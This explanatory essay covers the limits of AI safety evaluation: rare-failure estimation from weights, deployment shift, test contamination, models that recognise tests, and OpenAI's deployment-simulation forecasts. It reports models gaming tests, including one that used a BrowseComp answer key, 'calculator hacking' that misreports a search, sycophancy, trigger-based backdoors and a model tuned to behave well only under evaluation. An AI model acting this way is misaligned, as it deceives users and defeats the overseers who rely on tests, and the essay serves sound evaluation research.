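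With $N$ random inputs, sampling estimates a small probability $p$ with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. When $p$ is below $1/N$, this error is more than 100%, so guessing zero would be more accurate. When $p$ is a hundredth of $1/N$, here about two in a million, the error is 1,000%. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% at such probabilities, and sampling would need about six million inputs to match it. The cumulant method continued to beat all the other methods tested until $p$ was nearly 10,000 times smaller than $1/N$.

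Unlike importance sampling, the method does not need a second distribution that makes failures common. But the rare event in this experiment is an unusually large value of a total whose distribution is close to normal, and a few cumulants describe that kind of tail well. A trained model might instead fail only when its input contains a particular trigger, and the low-order cumulants of its activations could be almost the same with or without that failure.

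### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given an explanation of the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The explanation is a string of data that an algorithm can use, no longer than a constant multiple of the number of weights. It need not make sense to a person.

In ARC's first version, an estimator $G$ receives the weights $\theta$, an explanation $\pi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It can use about as much time as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, and its squared error must be no larger than that of averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random outputs. This version has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the average output.

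ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, a context $c$ and the rest, $x$. The estimator must estimate the average over $x$ for a context drawn at random:

$$\mathrm{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathrm{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x(M_\theta(c,x))\big] ,$$

where $M_\theta(c,x)$ is the network's output. If the context is a string of 50 bits, there are about $10^{15}$ different averages, far too many to list in an explanation of a network with a billion weights. The explanation has to contain something that helps with all of them.

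Last, the estimator must be mechanistic, a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Suppose an estimator's only information about a network's structure is an argument that the network's average output should be 0. It then runs the network on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, on the assumption that the tested inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, because the structural argument gives no reason to expect an output of 1 on the untested inputs. If the output is in fact always 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists.

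### Does structure always allow a match?

ARC's argument for the principle starts from a circuit with 100 input bits. The circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple calculation that assumes independence gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the outputs were independent coin tosses, a deviation of one percentage point over $2^{100}$ inputs would be practically impossible, so something about the circuit must cause it.

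One possible cause of the deviation is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs. The explanation can include these correlations so that the estimator can calculate their effect. Another possible cause is that the output depends only on the first ten bits. These have only 1,024 combinations, and a deviation of one point is quite ordinary in 1,024 coin tosses. In that case, the explanation specifies which bits matter, and the estimator checks all the combinations.

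If there is time to check only 512 combinations, the estimator can assume that half of the rest give an output of 1. If the unchecked outputs are treated as coin tosses, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. This is why ARC claims only that a mechanistic method can match sampling in every case. ARC hopes that a method with this property would do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

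The argument is persuasive for these examples, but it comes close to being circular. ARC holds that if an estimator does worse than sampling when given an explanation, the explanation must have been incomplete, so any failure can be attributed to missing structure. The principle gets its content from the claim that a sufficient explanation is always short. ARC supports this claim mainly with the intuition that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain far more structure than its own size.

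Wu and colleagues call the general conjecture bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. The cases ARC reports having solved involve random objects such as networks, logical formulas and matrices.

Even if the principle is true, it does not by itself solve the problem of rare failures. A method that only matches sampling is no more useful than sampling when the probability is far below $1/N$. The guarantee is also an average over random contexts, so it could hold for a network even if the estimate is badly wrong in a few dangerous contexts.

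ARC illustrates the hoped-for gain with a catastrophe that occurs only if three conditions hold together. If the conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million probability, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. An evaluator could estimate that probability from about three million samples, whereas direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$.

That estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If one input in a billion causes all three at once, the probability of catastrophe is at least $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate, even though each condition can still have a probability of one in a million. Three million samples would probably contain none of these inputs. The explanation would have to reveal the shared cause, or we would be confident in an estimate that was far too low.

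ARC does not require the estimator to check that its explanation is correct. It argues that some true facts about a network, such as an improbable average produced by a deliberate search, have no short proof. A version with checkable explanations would multiply the time needed by the number of weights, which ARC does not expect to be practical.

### Finding explanations of trained networks

A useful method also has to find the explanation. ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle assumes that a second algorithm can observe the whole training process and build the explanation alongside the weights in about the same time as training takes, which would roughly double the total computation. Nobody has shown that this is possible for a realistic network.

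Training may create the kind of correlation that cumulant propagation leaves out. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. A third unit computes $c = ab$. Every pair is uncorrelated, so a calculation that tracks only means and covariances gives a probability of 1/8 that all three equal 1. The true probability is 1/4, because $c$ is always 1 when $a$ and $b$ are. The third-order cumulant $\kappa(a,b,c)$ captures this dependence.

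In a wide random network, high-order cumulants are small enough to ignore, but in a trained one a few of them may be important. A layer of 256 units has about 2.8 million groups of three and 370 billion groups of six, so an algorithm cannot track them all. ARC suggests giving the algorithm advice about which ones to track, and updating the advice at every training step. ARC also proposed describing the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but it does not think this idea works in its original form.

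The evidence from training is still limited. ARC reports substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. Wu and colleagues used mechanistic estimates of the error to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. In a 2022 study they cite, Fischer and colleagues used a similar method based on means and covariances to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

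A further difficulty is that formulas can describe some input distributions, such as those of normal variables, board games or simulated physical environments, but not the text that users will send to a language model. ARC points out that a second network could generate realistic inputs from random numbers, and that an algorithm could analyse the two networks as one. The result would be an average over the generated inputs, which may differ from those in deployment.

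Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2025) studied low-probability estimation in small trained transformers (the standard design for language models) with one to four layers. They estimated the probability that a random input would make the model produce a particular rare token. One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. The other group, called activation extrapolation, fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extended it to rare outputs. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best.

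Neither approach deduces the probability fully from the weights. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search might never find an input that triggers this detection, and the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs might not show what it would do then. The weights contain the mechanism, but no existing method can reliably extract the probability of the changed behaviour from a trained model of realistic size.

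## From test conditions to deployment: what tests cannot identify

All the estimates so far, including those computed from weights, are averages over a stated input distribution. In deployment, users choose the inputs, and some may be unlike any in the tests. Running more tests of the same kind reduces sampling error but not the error from untested kinds of input.

### A worst-case range

Suppose a share $q$ of use is unlike anything tested. The model's failure rate is $r$ on the tested kinds of input and an unknown $u$ on the rest, so its overall failure rate is

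$$R = (1-q)\,r + q\,u .$$

Since $u$ must lie between 0 and 1,

$$(1-q)\,r \;\le\; R \;\le\; (1-q)\,r + q .$$

If $r$ is 1% and $q$ is 5%, the overall rate is between 0.95% and 5.95%. It is partially identified, like the success rate of the agent whose runs sometimes crashed. Increasing the number of tests from 10,000 to a million cuts the standard error of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points, but the range remains five points wide.

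A range this wide can leave it unclear which of two models fails more often. If a second model fails on 3% of inputs of the tested kinds, its overall failure rate is between 2.85% and 7.85%. In use, it could fail more often than the first model by up to 6.9 percentage points, or less often by up to 3.1.

Assumptions about the untested inputs narrow the range.

| Assumption about the untested inputs | Overall failure rate |
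|---|---|
| None | 0.95% to 5.95% |
| The model fails on them at least as often as on tested inputs | 1% to 5.95% |
| The model fails on them at most ten times as often | 0.95% to 1.45% |
| The model fails on them equally often | 1% |

An evaluator who reports the test result as the deployment rate makes the assumption in the last row, often without stating it. Testing a few randomly chosen inputs from the untested part is a better way to narrow the range. If the evaluator tests 60 such inputs and sees no failures, the zero-failure bound puts $u$ below 4.9% with 95% confidence. The overall rate is then between 0.95% and 1.19%.

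The formula assumes that the evaluator knows $q$, though before release $q$ is usually a guess. It also assumes that the tested kinds of input occur in the same proportions in use as in the tests. If they don't, the evaluator can reweight the results, as in the earlier example of school and olympiad problems. The formula also assumes that the model responds to a tested input the same way in use as in the tests. If that is false, no part of use counts as tested, $q$ is 100%, and the range runs from 0% to 100%.

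### Accuracy on inputs without known answers

After releasing a model, a developer may have millions of real inputs but no correct answers to compare with the model's outputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, ask when such inputs are enough to determine a classifier's accuracy. They assume the evaluator knows the exact distribution of inputs and correct labels in the tests, $p_s(x,y)$, and of inputs in deployment, $p_t(x)$. The only unknown is $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability that $y$ is the correct label for input $x$ in deployment.

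They prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the evaluator's assumptions allow only one $p_t(y \mid x)$. The "if" direction is simple, because the accuracy of a classifier $f$ is the average of $p_t(f(x) \mid x)$ over deployment inputs, and the evaluator can calculate this average once $p_t(y \mid x)$ is known.

For the other direction, suppose two versions of $p_t(y \mid x)$ remain possible. A classifier can give each input the label whose probability falls the most from the first version to the second. Label probabilities add up to 1 in both versions, so wherever the versions differ, at least one label is more likely under the first. This classifier is therefore more accurate under the first version than under the second, although the evaluator's data are identical in both cases.

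Suppose a program diagnoses flu whenever a patient coughs. In the tests, half of the patients have flu. 90% of those with flu cough, as do 30% of the others, so the program is right 80% of the time. After release, the share of patients who cough rises from 60% to 84%, and nobody has checked the diagnoses.

One explanation is that the clinic now gives priority to people with a cough. If so, a coughing patient still has a 75% chance of having flu, and a patient without a cough still has a 12.5% chance. This is called covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not. The program's accuracy is then 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%.

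Another explanation is a flu epidemic. More patients have flu, but patients with flu cough as often as before, and so do patients without it. This is called label shift, where the mix of labels changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not. A cough rate of 84% would then imply that 90% of patients have flu, and the program's accuracy would be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%.

The same records are thus consistent with accuracy falling to 77% or rising to 88%. A method that gives the right answer for covariate shift gives the wrong one for label shift. Without any assumption about the shift, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

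The covariate shift assumption, as Garg and colleagues state it, also requires that every deployment input could occur in the tests, which makes $q$ zero. The evaluator can then weight each test result by $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, which here is 1.4 for patients with a cough and 0.4 for those without.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method that uses the classifier's confidence in its answers. If the classifier gets 10% of the labelled test inputs wrong, the evaluator finds the confidence level that 10% of those inputs fall below. If 25% of the deployment inputs fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 25%. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The method fails if the correct answers change while the classifier stays confident, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem implies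 such failures.

### Tests that the model may have seen

A test can also become unrepresentative if the model trained on it, because a model that has memorised the answers may do much worse on other inputs from the same distribution. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies what an evaluator can conclude when the developer may have used the test set in training.

The evaluator can solve this problem by drawing new inputs with known answers after training has finished. The number of inputs needed for an error of $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, whatever the model and the input distribution. By a standard bound, about 4,600 are enough to estimate any failure rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

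Without fresh samples, evaluation works only if a limited number of distinct inputs accounts for nearly all use. Two models can both answer every test question correctly, while one also answers all other questions correctly and the other gets them all wrong. Their overall error rates then differ by $q$, the probability that a question in use is not in the test. Any estimate based on the test results is the same for both models, so it is wrong by at least $q/2$ for one of them.

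Talwar calls a distribution amenable if a small set of inputs covers most of it. In a large collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words, the 10,000 most common make up nearly 93% of the text. An evaluator could therefore assess a text-to-speech system on a moderate number of words, even if the system trained on all of them. Long conversations are not amenable, because few ever occur twice word for word. Testing on inputs the model may have trained on also takes more samples than testing on new ones. With $k$ distinct inputs, the number of samples needed to estimate the error rate to within $\alpha$ grows as $k/\alpha^2$, because the model could make its errors on inputs that are more common in use than in the sample.

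New unlabelled inputs help only if the evaluator also has enough labelled examples. Suppose the labelled examples fit two different rules for the correct answer, and the model follows one of them. The model is perfect if that rule is right and makes errors if it isn't. Its outputs are the same in both cases, so more unlabelled inputs cannot show which rule is right.

If the labelled examples fit only one possible rule, unlabelled inputs can reveal memorisation. Suppose each input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is "odd" if certain positions contain an odd number of ones. Suppose also that a model has memorised the labelled strings but looks at the wrong positions in all other strings. To check a labelled string $x$, the evaluator picks a random string $z$ and makes a third string by flipping every digit of $x$ where $z$ has a one. Under any rule of this type, the answer for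 $x$ is "odd" exactly when the answers for the other two strings differ. The model is unlikely to have memorised either of those strings, so its answers to them show what its usual rule would give for $x$.

This technique, called self-correction, needs a number of labelled and unlabelled strings roughly proportional to the strings' length. It works for problems with a known mathematical structure, which most requests to a language model lack. Talwar's guarantee weakens the further the model is from following any rule of the assumed type. The theory also assumes the samples come from the distribution of interest, so it doesn't cover new kinds of use.

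### Models that behave differently when tested

The methods above assume that a model responds to the same request in the same way whether or not it is part of a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give a name to the error that results when this is false. If $P_T$ is the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts and $P_D$ is its rate in deployment-like contexts on the same tasks, the evaluation differential is

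$$\mathrm{ED} = P_T - P_D .$$

An average over both contexts cannot identify the difference between a model's behaviour in trials that look like tests and trials that look like real use because, as in the earlier problem, there are two unknowns and only one measured sum. Suppose half of the trials are of each kind. One model always shows the behaviour in the test-like trials and never in the others. Another shows it with 50% probability in every trial. Both average 50%, but the difference between contexts is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second.

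An evaluator who records the context of each trial can calculate the two rates separately and subtract one from the other. This works only if some trials give the model inputs that resemble those it would receive in deployment. If every trial looks like a test to the model, the data contain no direct information about $P_D$.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the danger with hypothetical figures. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of cases in deployment. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25%, and the claim is false even though the test result was well within the limit.

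There is evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found and used the answer key. Anthropic also examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, which suggests that recognising a test affects behaviour.

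Behaviour can depend on the test format even when a model does not recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found a 24-point gap in a measure of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. A test containing only questions would give the wrong rate for users who mostly make statements.

### Conditions that the tests never meet

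Suppose a model misbehaves only under a condition that arises with probability $e$ in each independent test. As in the zero-failure calculation, the chance that the condition never arises in $m$ tests is $(1-e)^m$. If $e$ is 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that it never arises in 10,000 tests.

Missing the condition has little effect on the estimated failure rate if it is equally rare in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies conditions that are rare in tests but common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car that a company tested mostly in a dry climate. Let $\delta$ be the probability of the condition in use and $L$ the increase in the failure rate when it holds. He compares a safe model with an unsafe one and proves that any estimate based on $m$ test outputs has an expected error of at least

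$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-e)^m$$

for one of the two.

For example, suppose the condition holds in 20% of use and always causes a failure, while the safe model never fails. The two models' failure rates are then 20% and 0%. If the condition never occurs in the tests, both models produce the same outputs, and even the best compromise, an estimate of 10%, is wrong by 10 points for either model. With 10,000 tests and $e$ at 0.0001, the theorem gives an expected error of at least 1.8 points. A slightly more careful version of the same argument replaces the theorem's factor of a quarter with a half, which raises this lower bound to 3.7 points.

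The theorem has strong premises. When the condition is absent, the unsafe model's outputs must have exactly the same distribution as the safe model's, so they give no evidence of the hidden behaviour. The evaluator sees only outputs, draws test inputs independently from a fixed distribution, and has no access to deployment inputs. Srivastava also assumes that when the condition holds, the unsafe outputs are completely different from the safe ones, which makes the evaluator's task easier.

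Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava constructs conditions that follow no pattern, so $m$ tests chosen this way find one with probability at most $me$. But such a condition is, on average, just as rare in use as in tests, so missing it has little effect on the estimated failure rate. He needs cryptography to construct a condition that is common in use but that no feasible search can find. Deployment inputs contain a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the model misbehaves when the code is valid. The proof assumes that the evaluator cannot run the function that checks the code, and it relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

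Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies similar reasoning to alignment, which he represents as a hypothesis about how a model would behave in every possible interaction. He calls a hypothesis verifiable if it is identifiable from the test data. His theorem has three premises:

- The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible models include some that respond to signals of being tested.
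- At least two hypotheses agree on everything the tests can show and differ elsewhere.

So no behavioural test can tell those two hypotheses apart. The third premise already contains most of this conclusion, so the theorem matters in practice only if training can plausibly produce such models. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result.

He illustrates it with a simulated robot that must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One robot avoids lava everywhere. Another has learned to steer by the guardrails and fails without them. A third treats the guardrails as a sign of testing and takes dangerous shortcuts when they are missing. All three can pass every test, so tests can fail to distinguish a safe robot from an unsafe one even when neither intends to deceive.

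Santos-Grueiro also shows that a model can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it can tell them from real use. If tests and real use are equally common, the probability of any action differs between them by at most $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information, in nats, between what the model observes and whether it is in a test. If $I$ is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If the model can always tell tests from real use, $I$ is about 0.69 and the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it doesn't limit the difference. An evaluator can't easily establish that $I$ is small, because one detector's failure to spot tests doesn't show that a better detector would fail too.

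### How far the worst cases apply to actual models

These theorems show that certain models would defeat testing, but they do not give the probability that a particular developer's model is one of them. Srivastava states that his bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain hidden conditions. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise. This shows that someone can deliberately produce such a model with ordinary fine-tuning, but not how often one arises by accident.

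Models that learn from data usually respond to similar inputs in similar ways, so a failure that is common in one situation may also occur, less often, in nearby ones. That would violate Srivastava's premise of identical outputs and warn the evaluator. But evaluators can't rely on this similarity, because just rewording a request can greatly raise the probability of a harmful answer, as in the earlier Phi-4 results.

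The most direct evidence comes from forecasting a model's behaviour in use and then checking the forecast. If models generally behaved as the worst cases allow, such forecasts would often be badly wrong.

### Replaying past conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published the results of such a check in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model grades these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the same grader measures the actual rates in real conversations.

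The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. For the main test, the team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the forecasts as pre-registered without mentioning the revision.

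Williams and colleagues express errors as factors, so if the true rate is 10, forecasts of 20 and 5 are both wrong by a factor of two. According to OpenAI, the median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

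A high correlation between predicted and actual rates is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently much more common than others. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The forecasts registered before release were also closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20.

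The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. Where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in 8 of 11 cases. Across the releases, it also got the direction of such changes right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused problems before. The samples are small, and the team corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures after seeing the outcomes, though both corrections made the simulation look worse.

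### Where the forecast errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated the effect of old inputs from the effect of an unrealistic simulation. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so both the users' messages and the model matched deployment. Any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in older conversations with its simulated replies in its own.

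The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, using older conversations would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. For these releases, the change in what users asked therefore caused much smaller errors than a worst-case calculation would allow.

The team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough estimate without OpenAI's data, at least for ordinary chat.

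The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. A forecast of a single rate can therefore be right in one week and wrong in another.

### Whether the model could recognise the simulation

Williams and colleagues measured test recognition by asking GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from an evaluation or real use. They also searched its written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for reasoning about oversight.

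| Source of the records | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-bench programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the traditional tests as tests, but it flagged simulated conversations about as often as real ones. Some models might still be able to tell simulated conversations from real ones, since a detector that labels both "real use" when judging them separately could distinguish them when comparing them side by side.

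The team ran a side-by-side test for coding agents, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work. Running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm being forecast, so another language model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. When this model had no extra help, a detector mistook its imitation for the real responses in 11.6% of pairs. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model had the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. The team had refined the instructions for both the imitation and the detector over eight rounds, so a new detector might do better.

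### Rates that were too low to estimate

OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases, but a billion messages would contain about 5,000. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

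The method can reliably find new kinds of misbehaviour only if they are more common than that. The team aimed to detect any new kind occurring in at least 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming that their automated audit would notice anything that appeared ten times. The evidence for that assumption is limited. In a retrospective test, the audit found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, but this was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

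Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that favours conversations where misbehaviour is likely. This method would not help with failures that arise only from abilities or tools that users of the old model never had.

### Assumptions that the simulation replaces, and those that remain

Ordinary tests require an evaluator to assume that test prompts resemble real use and that the model treats both the same way. Deployment simulation uses actual conversations, so it doesn't need the first assumption, and it supports the second by measuring whether the model recognises that it is being tested. After release, the developer can also compare the forecasts with real rates and find errors that no amount of earlier testing would reveal.

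The study left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If this excluded use makes up 30% of all use, and a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies in the remaining use, then without further assumptions the overall rate could be anything from 7 in 100,000 to just over 30%. The upper limit is implausible, but the study's data do not rule it out.

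The method also assumes that future users will behave like recent ones. This assumption held fairly well between successive versions of GPT-5. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about a model with substantially new abilities, because those abilities could change what people ask for.

Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release cannot reveal errors that the graders make consistently. Suppose they miss half of all deceptive replies in both simulated and real conversations. An otherwise accurate forecast would then match the measured rate, but both would be half the true rate. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to identify its intentions. If a future model's reasoning no longer showed those intentions, the measured rates could fall while the behaviour stayed the same. Detecting such errors would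 require evidence that doesn't come from the graders, such as human investigation of a random sample of conversations.
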